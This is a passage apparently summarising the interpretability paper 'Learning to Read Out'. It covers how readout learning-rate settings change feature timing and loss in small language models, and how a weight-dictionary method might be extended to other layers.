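Here the probe and the model predicted how common the next token is instead of a verb form. At steps 256 and 512, the gap was largest with the slow readout and smallest with the fast one. The fourth model had a normal readout but reached its full learning rate in half the time, and its features peaked at the same step as the normal model's.

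After 0.27 billion tokens, the loss of the model with the fast readout was 1.20 nats lower than the normal model's, but by the end of training the difference was only about 0.01 nats. Someone comparing training methods at an early checkpoint could easily have preferred the fast readout because of this temporary advantage.

This is better evidence of cause and effect than the swaps, because only the learning rate changed. But each setting was run only once. The readout also makes up 42% of these models' weights, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its influence may well be weaker in larger models.

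### Weights outside the readout

The readout is one matrix at the end of the model, so a dictionary fitted to it describes how the final hidden state affects token scores, but not how the model computes that state. It can't show when an intermediate layer develops a feature that recognises repeated text, or what any layer does with a particular sentence. Researchers still need to run the model on text to find out whether a readout feature affects behaviour.

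The method should extend easily to the input embedding, because that matrix also has one row per token. Other matrices also have rows that keep their positions during training, but those rows correspond to neurons, which have no predefined meaning. There are also far fewer neurons in a layer than tokens in the vocabulary. A feed-forward layer in Pythia-160M has 3,072 neurons, so a dictionary with 24,576 features would have eight times as many features as examples and could memorise them.

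*Learning to Read Out* mentions no study that has tracked a shared dictionary of weights in other layers through training. Other methods break a model's weights into parts, but typically at a single checkpoint. As a simpler next step, the paper proposes measuring how fast the weights of every layer change to see whether the parts of the model settle at different times.
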